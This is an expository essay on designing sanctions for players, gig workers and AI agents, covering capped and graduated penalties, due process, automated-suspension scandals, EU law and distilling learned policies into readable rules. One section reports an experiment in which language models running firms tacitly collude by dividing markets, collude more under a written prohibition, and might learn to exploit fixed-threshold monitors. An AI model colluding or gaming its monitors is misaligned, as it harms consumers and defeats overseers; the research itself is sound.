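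Treating inability as refusal is easier to correct. The rule could ignore rounds in which a player had no real choice and use the last round in which they had one. That alone would not let the free rider back in, since their last real choice was to give nothing, but it would protect someone whose offer had become too small for other reasons. The rule could also compare the fraction, rather than the amount, that each player returned of their offer. This would help players with small offers recover, but it would also rank someone who returned both of their 2 units above someone who returned 45 out of 50.

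### Caps, floors and penalties that rise with the breach

The simplest remedy is to cap the sanction. If the cap is 40 and a breach is worth 10, the deterrence condition requires the institution to detect at least a quarter of breaches. The cap therefore shifts part of the burden of deterrence from the people sanctioned to the institution's monitoring budget. An institution that can't afford this monitoring has to tolerate some breaches or make them less profitable.

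In the common pool, a cap on the length of exclusion means that the manager must eventually make an offer to a player who may keep it. Suppose a player's exclusion ends when the pool holds 100 units, and the manager offers them an equal share of 25. The other players would have sent back 80 percent of those 25 units, or 20, which would have grown to 28. The pool therefore ends up 28 units smaller if the returning player keeps everything again, and no smaller if they now give as much as the others.

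A floor guarantees people a minimum whatever they have done. In the game, it should be large enough to let a player contribute again, and outside the laboratory it might be enough work or income to live on. Bentham and von Hirsch both give reasons for a floor. Bentham wanted legislators to consider how the same penalty affects people differently, and von Hirsch measures severity by what a penalty typically does to someone's quality of life. Losing three days of work may only inconvenience a courier who has savings, but it may lead to eviction for one who has none.

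If the floor is 5 percent of the pool and one player keeps it every round, the other three have to send back about 75 percent of their offers, instead of 71, to stop the pool from shrinking. If three players keep the floor amount and return nothing, the fourth would have to send back 84 percent. A floor does little harm when few players abuse it, but it can make a failing pool collapse. A very low floor would not help much, because a player with a tiny offer can hardly take part.

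Penalties that rise with the breach deal with Stigler's problem. In the four-player public goods game, a player gains 0.6 coins for each coin they keep. If detection is certain, charging slightly more than 0.6 for each coin kept makes keeping any coin unprofitable. A flat fine of 13 would also stop a calculating player from free riding. But someone who kept a single coin by mistake would pay 13 for a gain of 0.6, and could then recover 11.4 of the fine by keeping the other 19 coins. The vote-seeking planner had a similar fault, since players below its threshold could do worse by giving a little than by giving nothing.

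A rising scale requires the institution to measure how large each breach was, which is harder than detecting it. The scale can also become too elaborate. Bentham warned that people can't keep very fine distinctions in mind, and that a code full of them loses its effect. A learned policy that varies a sanction with forty rounds of history makes such distinctions, so a rule with three or four bands will often be better, even if it fits each case less exactly.

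### Sanctions that start small

Ostrom lists graduated sanctions among the features of lasting institutions. A user who breaks a rule receives a light penalty at first, and a heavier one only if the breach is serious or repeated. Stigler gives an economic reason for starting gently. A first offence may be almost accidental, and with each further observation the authority learns more about whether the person is likely to offend again.

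The same reasoning shows how a ladder protects people from errors. Suppose a monitor is wrong 10 percent of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of being flagged in three checks in a row is 0.1 percent for someone who always complies and 73 percent for a persistent free rider. A severe sanction that requires three flags in a row will rarely hit an innocent person. This protection fails when the errors have a lasting cause. A household with a faulty water meter would climb the ladder as quickly as one that was wasting water.

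Starting with only a warning also leaves the first breach unpunished, and anyone who can return under a new name can escape punishment again. For AI agents, the institution would have to record breaches against the operator, because an operator can replace an agent in seconds.

Theories of proportionality disagree about how far penalties should rise for repeat offences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many retributivists object to heavier penalties for repeat offenders because they amount to punishing the first offence twice. Von Hirsch prefers to reduce the penalty modestly for first offenders, in recognition of human weakness, and to withdraw the reduction gradually if they offend again. The penalty then rises only until it reaches what the offence deserves. Bentham would let it go higher when the offence indicates a habit, so that it also outweighs the profit from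 earlier undetected offences. Permanent exclusion for a series of small breaches could therefore be proportionate on Bentham's view but not on von Hirsch's.

### Limits built into training

Designers can also change what a planner is able to learn, for example by adding the harm from sanctions to its objective with a weight, as Koster and colleagues did with inequality. The weight determines how much a sanction must raise earnings before the planner will use it. If each round of exclusion lowers the planner's score by 2 points, the planner will still exclude a player whenever this raises earnings by more than 2.

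Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit instead. The designers choose something to restrict, such as the average number of rounds for which a player is excluded, and a maximum, *d*. If *J* is the planner's ordinary score and *C* is the amount of exclusion it causes, a common method is to train it to maximize

*J* − *λ* × (*C* − *d*)

The number *λ* sets the weight of the planner's penalty for exceeding the limit. During training, it rises while the planner exceeds the limit and falls when the planner is within it, until the planner no longer gains by going over.

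This kind of limit usually applies to an average, so a planner can meet it while sanctioning a few people very heavily. If the limit is an average of two rounds of exclusion per player, a planner can comply by excluding one player in twenty for all 40 rounds and nobody else. Each person needs a limit that applies to their own case, which the designers can write into the software that carries out the planner's decisions. For example, the software could raise any offer below 5 units to 5. The designers should add this limit before training, so that the planner learns to manage the pool within it. A planner that learned to rely on exclusion and then lost that option might do worse than a simple formula. The software limit also holds when real people behave differently from the simulated players, whereas a limit on simulated averages may not.

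On the same objective and with the same simulated players, the best policy within a limit can't score higher than the best policy without one. Koster and colleagues provide the nearest evidence of how much lower it might score. In their simulations, total earnings fell as they raised the weight on equality, but with real players their one-line rule made earnings more equal while reducing the total little or not at all. Neither result directly measures how much a cap or a floor lowers the score, so designers would have to train planners with several different limits and compare them.

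### A ladder for firms run by language models

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a complete ladder of sanctions for collusion on language models that ran competing firms. Two firms could each make two products, and the price of a product fell as the firms made more of it. The firms could raise prices without communicating if each left one product to the other. Earlier research had found that language models do this when told only to make a profit.

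The researchers set GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against one another, for six pairings in all. Each pairing played 15 games under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had only the market's rules. In the second, their instructions also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, the firms faced sanctions.

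A program checked each round for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output in step or one firm dominating a product. It used fixed thresholds and no language model. Another program then moved firms up or down a published ladder:

| Step | What happened to the firm |
|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, with no loss of money |
| Fine | 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 |
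| Suspension | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds |
| Ways back | Warnings and suspensions expired; two rounds of improvement earned a credit that lowered the fine by one level |

Every round, each firm read a notice of its own status, the other firm's status and how it could recover. The program never changed a firm's decisions.

The researchers graded collusion in each game by how specialised the firms were and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with ordinary competition. They counted it as severe if, for example, a firm was more than two and a half times as specialised as it would be under competition.

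| | No governance | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Games with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Collusion fell in all six pairings under the sanctions. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, and when GPT-5 Mini played against itself, it colluded more with the prohibition than without it. This supports the argument in Pierucci and colleagues' theoretical paper that written instructions alone are a poor way to control agents under pressure to perform. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but an operator would have to test that.

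The program often applied the ladder's sanctions rather than only threatening them. In 90 games, it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and firms in 81 of the games received at least one sanction. It used suspension, the heaviest step, sparingly, and blocked 244 requested suspensions because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. Firms earned only 30 credits. The program punished firms a lot for a system meant to make compliance profitable, though much of the punishment may have come while the models were still learning what the notices meant.

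The size of the fines does not closely fit any of the three standards. The fines depended on a firm's whole profit, while both deterrence and desert would base them on the part that came from collusion. A firm that earned $1,400 in a round, of which $140 came from collusion, would pay $490 at the lowest level. At the highest level it would lose all $1,400, so it would keep nothing from that round whether it colluded or competed. This is Stigler's problem again. Only the prospect of returning to a lower level or being suspended could still influence the firm, which is why the ways back matter.

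The measured success may also be partly an artefact, because the program punished specialisation and market dominance, and the researchers used the same two signs to grade collusion. Firms could have learned to make some of both products while keeping prices high in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. The test also included only two firms, which had no way to communicate. The experiment had no condition with a flat fine, so we can't tell whether the gradual steps helped or whether any costly sanction would have worked.

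People designed this ladder of sanctions, which software then applied to AI agents. The researchers wrote its steps, tried a small number of settings for the fines and credits, and chose one before running the games they reported. They can therefore explain why a warning comes before a fine, whereas nobody can give such a reason for the common-pool planner's exclusions. Their selection still partly resembled training, because they discarded settings that failed to suppress severe collusion, and a milder ladder might have worked as well.

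## Notice, reasons and appeal: what a sanctioned person is owed

A cap limits how much a sanction can take from someone, but it doesn't prevent an institution from sanctioning the wrong person. Due process is the legal term for the steps an authority owes people before, or soon after, it takes something from them. Much of its purpose is contestability, which means that a sanctioned person can in practice challenge the facts, how the rule was applied or the rule itself, and get the decision changed.

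The debate about due process and software goes back to Danielle Citron's article *Technological Due Process* (2008). American law traditionally separates making a rule, which calls for public notice and comment, from applying it to one person, who is entitled to notice and a hearing. Citron argued that automation blurs the two, so neither set of safeguards applies. Programmers alter a policy when they turn it into code, usually without meaning to, and the code then decides thousands of cases before anyone detects the change. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system.

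In Colorado, people could at least find the errors by comparing the code with the law. A learned policy has no original text to compare it with.

### Seven safeguards and a learned policy

The authority has to publish its rule in advance. Publishing a neural network's weights isn't enough, because nobody can learn from them what to do. Retraining makes this worse because it can change the rule without changing any written document. A courier who declined three jobs in ten without penalty in May may lose work for doing the same in June. The operator could reduce the problem by updating the network only on announced dates and judging people by the version in force when they acted.

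Notice means telling a particular person what they are accused of doing, in time for them to respond. The common-pool planner gave no notice, though its players could see when their offer dropped to zero. Partial sanctions are easier to miss. A courier who gets eight offers a day instead of twelve may assume it's a slow week.

Reasons connect the facts to the rule, and a readable rule provides them much better than a neural network does. Suppose four players in the common-pool game each receive 50 units, three send back 40 and the fourth sends back 10. The pool grows to 182 units, and under the one-line rule that Koster and colleagues wrote, the fourth player's next offer is about 18. A clerk with a calculator can work out that sending back 20 would have raised that offer to about 41, partly because the rule gives more weight to equal shares when the pool is fuller.

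An engineer could get a similar answer from the planner's network by changing one input and running it again. But that answer holds only for that case and may not help the player in the next round. It also shows the player what would have changed the result, but not why they deserved it.

A hearing lets people supply facts that the authority doesn't have. The planner takes in nine numbers, and none of them can record that a player's internet connection failed. So a person has to hear the player's explanation and be able to change the outcome.

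The decider should also be impartial. A network has no personal ties, but it has been trained to meet the operator's objective. If the operator's own staff hear the courier's complaint, the operator's interest influences both the sanction and the review. An appeal also needs a different decider, because the network would only repeat its answer.

A remedy should put a wrongly sanctioned person back where they would have been without the sanction. An operator can easily repay a courier's lost wages, but a wrongful suspension may also have lowered the courier's rating, and the record of it may go into the data for the next training run. Unless the operator corrects both the rating and the training data, the mistake can count against the courier again.

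When an AI agent is sanctioned, these safeguards mostly protect the person who runs it or depends on it, so notice should go to that person as well as to the agent. The procedure can also take much less time and effort. A marketplace could send an agent the charge, receive its logs in reply and check them against its own records within seconds, so it has little reason to suspend the agent before reviewing its response.

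### How much procedure is enough

No library can hold a trial over each late book. The US Supreme Court set out a way to decide how much procedure the constitution requires in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court weighs three things:

- the interest that the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard

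George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because he would receive back payments if he won. But back payments could not undo the harm Justice Brennan described in his dissent. The family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and creditors had taken the furniture, so parents and children slept in one bed.

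The test binds public bodies in the United States and not private platforms, but any institution can do the weighing. Suppose 2 percent of a platform's 10,000 couriers break a rule. A detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest. It catches 190 of the 200 rule-breakers but flags 294 of the 9,800 who complied. Of the 484 people the platform sanctions, 61 percent are innocent. This happens even though the detector isn't especially bad, because compliant couriers outnumber rule-breakers 49 to 1.

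To apply the test, suppose that each wrongful sanction costs a courier €500, that each review costs the platform €40, and that a careful reviewer clears 80 percent of innocent couriers and, by mistake, 10 percent of guilty ones. The other rows assume either that one innocent courier in five appeals and gets all the money back, or that a hurried reviewer agrees with the detector 98 percent of the time.

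| Procedure | Innocent couriers left with the loss | Rule-breakers sanctioned | Loss to innocent couriers | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 294 | 190 | €147,000 | €0 |
| Appeal afterwards | 235 | 190 | €117,500 | €2,360 |
| Careful review of every case beforehand | 59 | 171 | €29,500 | €19,360 |
| Hurried review of every case beforehand | 288 | 186 | €144,000 | €19,360 |

Compared with appeals alone, careful review saves innocent couriers €88,000, but it costs the platform €17,000 more and lets 19 more rule-breakers go. On these figures, careful review is worth having unless each of those 19 does more than about €3,700 of harm. Hurried review costs as much as careful review and achieves almost nothing.

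The reversal rate in the appeal row makes the detector look more accurate than it is. Only 39 percent of the people it flagged were guilty, but the platform could truthfully report that it had reversed 59 of 484 sanctions, or 12 percent, which suggests that the detector is right 88 percent of the time. The reversals don't include wrongly sanctioned people who didn't know they could appeal or couldn't spare the time.

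The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected soon after the ruling that this calculus values procedure only for the errors it prevents. Someone who loses their income without a chance to respond has a complaint even if the decision was correct. The calculation is also easy to bias, because an institution knows exactly what its reviewers cost but can only guess how a week without pay affects the person it sanctions.

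### Four things to challenge

A courier whom a platform suspends for declining too many jobs might have any of four complaints.

| What the courier challenges | Example | Who could put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The courier declined two jobs, and the record shows twelve | A clerk who can check and correct the record |
| The application | The rule exempts unsafe jobs, and the courier declined because of ice | A reviewer who knows the rule and its exceptions |
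| The rule | The limit is too low for anyone working in a hilly district | Whoever can change the rule for everybody |
| The objective | The platform trained its system on deliveries per hour and left out injuries | Whoever decided what training should maximize |

Most appeal systems handle only the first two. They usually review a decision about one person and, if it was wrong, replace it with a different one. The treaty on platform work that the International Labour Organization adopted in June 2026 is typical. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026), workers can request a written explanation and a review, with appropriate human involvement, of significant automated decisions such as a suspension. A worker who thinks the rule itself is unreasonable has to challenge it some other way.

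Courts sometimes provide the other route. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system cut workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Correcting one rider's record would not have fixed that, because the facts were right and the software had applied the rule as designed.

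An objective is harder to challenge because the people who chose it may never have written down what they left out. Workers can raise it in collective bargaining and citizens with a legislature, but an individual seldom has anyone to appeal to.

If a policy is unreadable, nobody can state its rules or show that the operator misapplied one. A courier can still dispute the facts or object to the whole policy, but can't make the most ordinary kind of appeal, that the rule doesn't cover this case.

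### Three failures of simple systems

The best-known disasters of automated sanctioning mostly involved hand-written rules or simple arithmetic. They are evidence about procedure, and only indirectly about learned policies.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the system divided the year's income by 26. Someone who had no income for half the year and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they were properly on benefits. The government then left it to the recipient to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

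When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement over the Robodebt scheme in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Robodebt also shows that a rule can survive successful appeals when people can challenge only their own case. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled for individuals on the ground that averaging income could not prove a debt. The department accepted these losses rather than appeal to the next level, where a ruling would have been public, and went on averaging everyone else's income until November 2019.

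The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it used from 2013 to find fraud in unemployment claims. MiDAS spread earnings evenly over periods in which people had worked for only part of the time, then treated the mismatch as a sign of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked. If a claimant didn't reply within about ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud by default. The penalty was repayment plus up to four times the sum, with interest.

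When the agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made with no human involvement, it reversed 93 percent of them. The notice didn't reach people and the system treated their silence as proof, so the two weak safeguards compounded each other.

A learned model played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but people made the rule that ruined families. The tax authority used a self-learning risk model to pick applications for staff to examine, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory and unlawful use of nationality data. The rule came from officials, who read the law as all or nothing. A parent who received €10,000 and left €200 of their own contribution unpaid could have to repay the full €10,000.

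In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families whose payments the authority had stopped over suspicions about a childminding agency. Tens of thousands of parents eventually turned out to be victims. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Parents had been able to go to court all along, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, which shows that an appeal against a rule helps only if the judges are willing to question it.

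Investigators could explain what had gone wrong in Australia and Michigan because the systems used rules a person can follow, such as dividing annual income by 26. A learned policy could make an equally crude mistake in a form that no tribunal would recognise.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has applied across the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

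The word "solely" appears to leave a loophole for a company that lets software produce a score and has an employee act on it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had scored a woman before a lender refused her a loan. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could cover a planner that only recommends exclusions, if managers nearly always follow its recommendations.

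In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. It might be enough to tell people how much the outcome would have changed if their personal data had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

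Even a neural network can probably meet that standard, since an engineer can rerun it with different data. But an explanation such as "two more deliveries would have kept your account open" leaves out whether it was reasonable to require two more.

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further for people who find work through apps. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Platforms must also tell workers about automated systems before introducing changes that affect their working conditions, which would cover many cases of retraining. Simet and Bacciarelli explain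 that companies must consult workers' representatives before changing those systems, which gives workers a collective way to challenge the rule.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a national law puts it into effect, so most of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers still depend on the GDPR.

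The GDPR may become weaker on this point. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the package would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that a company may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. The amendment was still a proposal in August 2026.

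These laws mainly regulate who applies a rule. If an AI system designed a platform's suspension policy and human managers applied it, Article 22 would do little to regulate how the policy was designed. Requiring a human to decide also doesn't guarantee that the human understands the rule they are applying.

### The Uber fine

The largest test of Article 22 so far concerns suspensions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically and temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. The regulator found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told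 drivers enough about them, but that it had since stopped.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. It went to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, dates the collective complaint to 2020, so the drivers waited about six years for this ruling. A remedy this slow may deter companies, but it does little for a driver who needed the income in 2020.

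Uber disputes important parts of this. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. The company called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. It also said its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

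The figure of 126 covers one year and one ground. It leaves out everyone the system suspended over suspected fraud, so it can't show how many drivers lost income. Uber's claim about permanent deactivation contradicts the regulator's finding, and the courts will have to settle the dispute. But even if Uber is right, a short suspension can cost a driver a week's rent. The regulator based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85 percent of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4 percent. So a small number of victims would not by itself make the fine wrong, though a court may still find it too high.

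Little in the case depends on whether the software learned its thresholds or an engineer set them. CNIL describes no human intervention at all, so it did not have to say how much would have been enough.

### When a human reviewer changes nothing

An earlier case against Uber did raise that question. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's dismissal of drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees in Kraków had made the decisions. The court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what those employees knew or were qualified to judge, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before dismissing them.

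In Michigan, the agency's later review found that about 44 percent of the fraud findings were still wrong in cases where staff had played some part. The figure was 93 percent where staff had played no part, though the two groups of cases may have differed from the start.

One psychological explanation is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit. Students who had a computer aid often followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the requirement helps justify systems nobody should be using. The experiments on AI judges support this, since a human who barely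 looks at a decision still makes it seem fair.

According to the law firm DLA Piper, the problem is how organisations arrange the work. They document that a person is in the loop, but give that person little time, information or authority and treat the system's recommendation as the default. The manager who approves 400 suspensions an hour has nine seconds for each.

When a reviewer rarely disagrees with the machine, the reviewer may be approving its decisions without checking them, or the machine may usually be right. Telling which requires comparing the rate of disagreement with the machine's error rate. In the 10,000-courier example, a careful reviewer would overturn 254 of the 484 flags, or just over half, so a reviewer who overturned 2 percent would plainly not be checking them. But a platform that doesn't know its detector's error rate can't tell whether 2 percent is too low. A better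 check is to slip in cases where the right answer is already known. If 50 of the files in the queue belong to couriers who certainly did nothing wrong, and the reviewer approves 45 of those suspensions, the review isn't working.

Regulators have begun to describe what meaningful human oversight requires. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), considers oversight meaningful when it is active and improves the decisions. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority argued in a 2025 draft that assessors must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case warrants. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can interpret an output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that overseers are also supposed to stay aware of their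 own automation bias, though awareness may not be enough to counter it.

Changing the task would probably do more. Reviewers could read the file and write down a provisional view before they see the machine's recommendation. They would still know that every file had triggered a flag, so the platform should mix in files that triggered none. At half an hour each, the 484 flagged cases take 242 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work, and an equal number of unflagged files would double that. Reviewers also need a way to contact the courier, and they shouldn't have to fear for their jobs if they often disagree with the system. The Platform Work Directive protects them from dismissal for overriding automated decisions. If approving a suspension takes one click while reversing it takes a two-page memo, reviewers will approve, so both should require written reasons.

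This arithmetic doesn't depend on the reviewer being human. A second AI system, built separately and given the whole file, might well catch more mistakes than a tired employee, and operators should use one. But it would not meet the directive's requirement, and it can't be held accountable for the result or decide that the platform should stop using a rule. These are reasons to keep a person in charge even where a machine reviews the files better.

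Access to a review matters as much as its quality. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas that Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those. These are workers' own accounts, but they suggest that many suspensions would be overturned on review. Someone has to request that review, however, and PPC Land reports that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. When a suspension would take away someone's income, the platform should therefore review the case before the suspension takes effect, without waiting for a request. Where delay would be dangerous, as when a driver may have assaulted a passenger, it could suspend the worker first and keep paying them until the review is over.

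An unreadable policy limits what reviewers can check, however much time and authority they have. They can verify that a courier declined twelve jobs, but when deciding whether twelve refusals justify a suspension, they can only trust the policy's output or substitute their own opinion. Two reviewers with the same file may then reach opposite results.

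## Turning a learned policy into rules people can read

A reviewer can check a suspension against a rule only if somebody has written the rule down. Engineers can often do this for an already trained network by distillation, which means fitting a readable rule to the network's decisions. The rule can be a formula, a decision tree, a short program or a text, as long as a person can follow it by hand. Koster and colleagues used a looser method than distillation for the common-pool planner. They studied its behaviour, then wrote a formula that kept its main features. A distilled rule can appear very accurate and still get the sanctions wrong.

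### Distillation step by step

Suppose a network only has to decide, for each player in each round of the common-pool game, whether to make an offer or cut the player off. Engineers could distil it like this:

1. Run the network in many simulated games.
2. Record every situation and what the network did. One row might read "pool at 120, player sent back 10 percent, no offer".
3. Choose the form of the rule, for example a decision tree with at most eight endings.
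4. Have a program search for the version of the rule that reproduces most of the recorded decisions.
5. Put this rule in charge of new games in place of the network.
6. Where these games reach situations that the records don't cover, find out what the network would have done there, add its answers to the records and fit the rule again.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. This one might start with "Is the pool below 150?" and, if the answer is yes, go on to "Did the player send back less than half?" Each path ends in a decision, called a leaf.

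More work is needed after step 4, because a copy that does well on the records can still fail once it makes the decisions itself. If the network nearly always keeps the pool above 150, the records contain few games with a low pool. When a few small mistakes by the copy bring the pool down to 90, it has to decide in a situation it has no examples of. It makes worse mistakes there, so the pool falls further. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes DAGGER, a 2011 algorithm that addresses this by collecting games from the current copy and training the next one on those and all earlier games.

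### VIPER and costly mistakes

The classic method for decision trees is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It builds on DAGGER but also uses the network's estimates of how much each action matters. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total score to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the network from then on, and let *V*(*s*) be the score to expect from following the network throughout. VIPER gives each situation the weight

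*V*(*s*) − the lowest *Q*(*s*, *a*) of any action

which is the loss from making the worst possible choice there. Before fitting each new tree, it redraws the training examples so that situations appear in proportion to their weights. If the worst decision with a full pool would reduce expected earnings from 1,000 to 990, that situation has a weight of 10. If the worst decision with a nearly empty pool would reduce them from 600 to 50, the weight is 550, and the tree sees such a situation 55 times as often as it otherwise would relative to the full pool.

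Bastani and colleagues use an artificial game to prove that choosing the copy that agrees most often with the original policy can mean choosing a worse one. A player moves along a line of positions, and the best policy goes left until it reaches a turning that leads to the largest reward. In a game of 300 steps, a copy that always goes left agrees with the best policy on all but one step, but it misses the turning and scores nothing. A copy that always goes right agrees on only one step, yet it reaches a different reward and scores more than 299 of the 300 possible points.

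The weighting also made trees smaller. To play the video game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), while DAGGER needed 7,967. For a simplified version of Pong, 31 nodes were enough, and a program could then check every possible starting position. The check showed that the paddle could miss the ball near the edge of the screen. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to handle this case, ran the check again and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not have this flaw, but the researchers could not tell whether it had others.

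VIPER's weights measure only losses to the planner's objective, which is a serious gap when the policy imposes sanctions. Cutting off an innocent player while the pool is almost full may hardly affect the pool, so VIPER would give the mistake little weight. Designers who want a faithful copy of the sanctions need to include the sanctioned person's loss in the weights.

Size is also a problem, because hardly anyone could say what a tree with 769 nodes requires as a whole, even though anyone can trace a single decision through it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this distinction and says that people can't do a deep tree's calculations themselves. *SPOT* (2025) suggests optimizing a small tree directly for its score, without using a teacher.

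Another option is to grow a large decision tree and prune it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) count how often games pass through each node, cut the least visited ones and test the tree again after each cut. If the score falls too far, they put the nodes back, and they log every edit they accept. They found that some rarely visited nodes were crucial to the score, and the nodes that impose sanctions may well be of this kind.

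### The fidelity trap

Fidelity is the share of decisions on which the readable rule and the network agree. Suppose engineers compare three rules with the network on 10,000 recorded situations, 100 of which led to a sanction.

| Rule | Network's sanctions it reproduces | Sanctions it adds | Overall fidelity | Share of its own sanctions that match the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sanctions anyone | 0 of 100 | 0 | 99% | – |
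| Sanctions too readily | 80 of 100 | 120 | 98.6% | 40% |
| Close copy | 90 of 100 | 10 | 99.8% | 90% |

If the network sanctions people in only 1 percent of cases, a rule that never sanctions anyone has 99 percent fidelity and can score higher than a rule that reproduces most of the sanctions. A council given only the overall figure would learn almost nothing about who gets punished. The engineers should report how many of the network's sanctions the rule reproduces and how many of the rule's sanctions the network would also have imposed. They should also compare severity, because otherwise a rule that excludes someone for 40 rounds would count as agreeing with a network that chose three.

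Testing a rule on rare sanctions also requires a lot of records. A thousand situations would contain only about ten sanctions, and a rule that misses one sanction in five would still get all ten right about 11 percent of the time. Checking group earnings doesn't solve this, because a pruning program could remove a branch that spares the occasional player who had nothing to send back, and earnings might hardly change.

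Rules that perfectly copy a learned policy also copy any flaws in its sanctions. The common-pool planner sometimes cut off players who had just sent back a sizable amount, and a perfect copy would do the same. Distillation is useful because it can reveal such decisions, but people then have to decide whether to copy them.

### Programs instead of trees

Some rules that fit in a short formula would need a very long decision tree. For example, Koster and colleagues' one-line rule follows a smooth curve, which a tree could only approximate by splitting the pool into many bands. *SPOT* describes an early alternative, neurally directed program search, which trains a network and then searches for a program that mimics it.

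More recent methods differ mainly in who or what writes the program. *DiPRL* (2026) learns programs that branch only through if-else statements. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes the structure of the program and a numerical search sets its parameters. The one-line rule came about in a similar way, except that people wrote the formula. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) reports the same tradeoff as with trees. Programs with more layers can perform better, but people find large ones hard to understand, so the researchers stopped at four layers.

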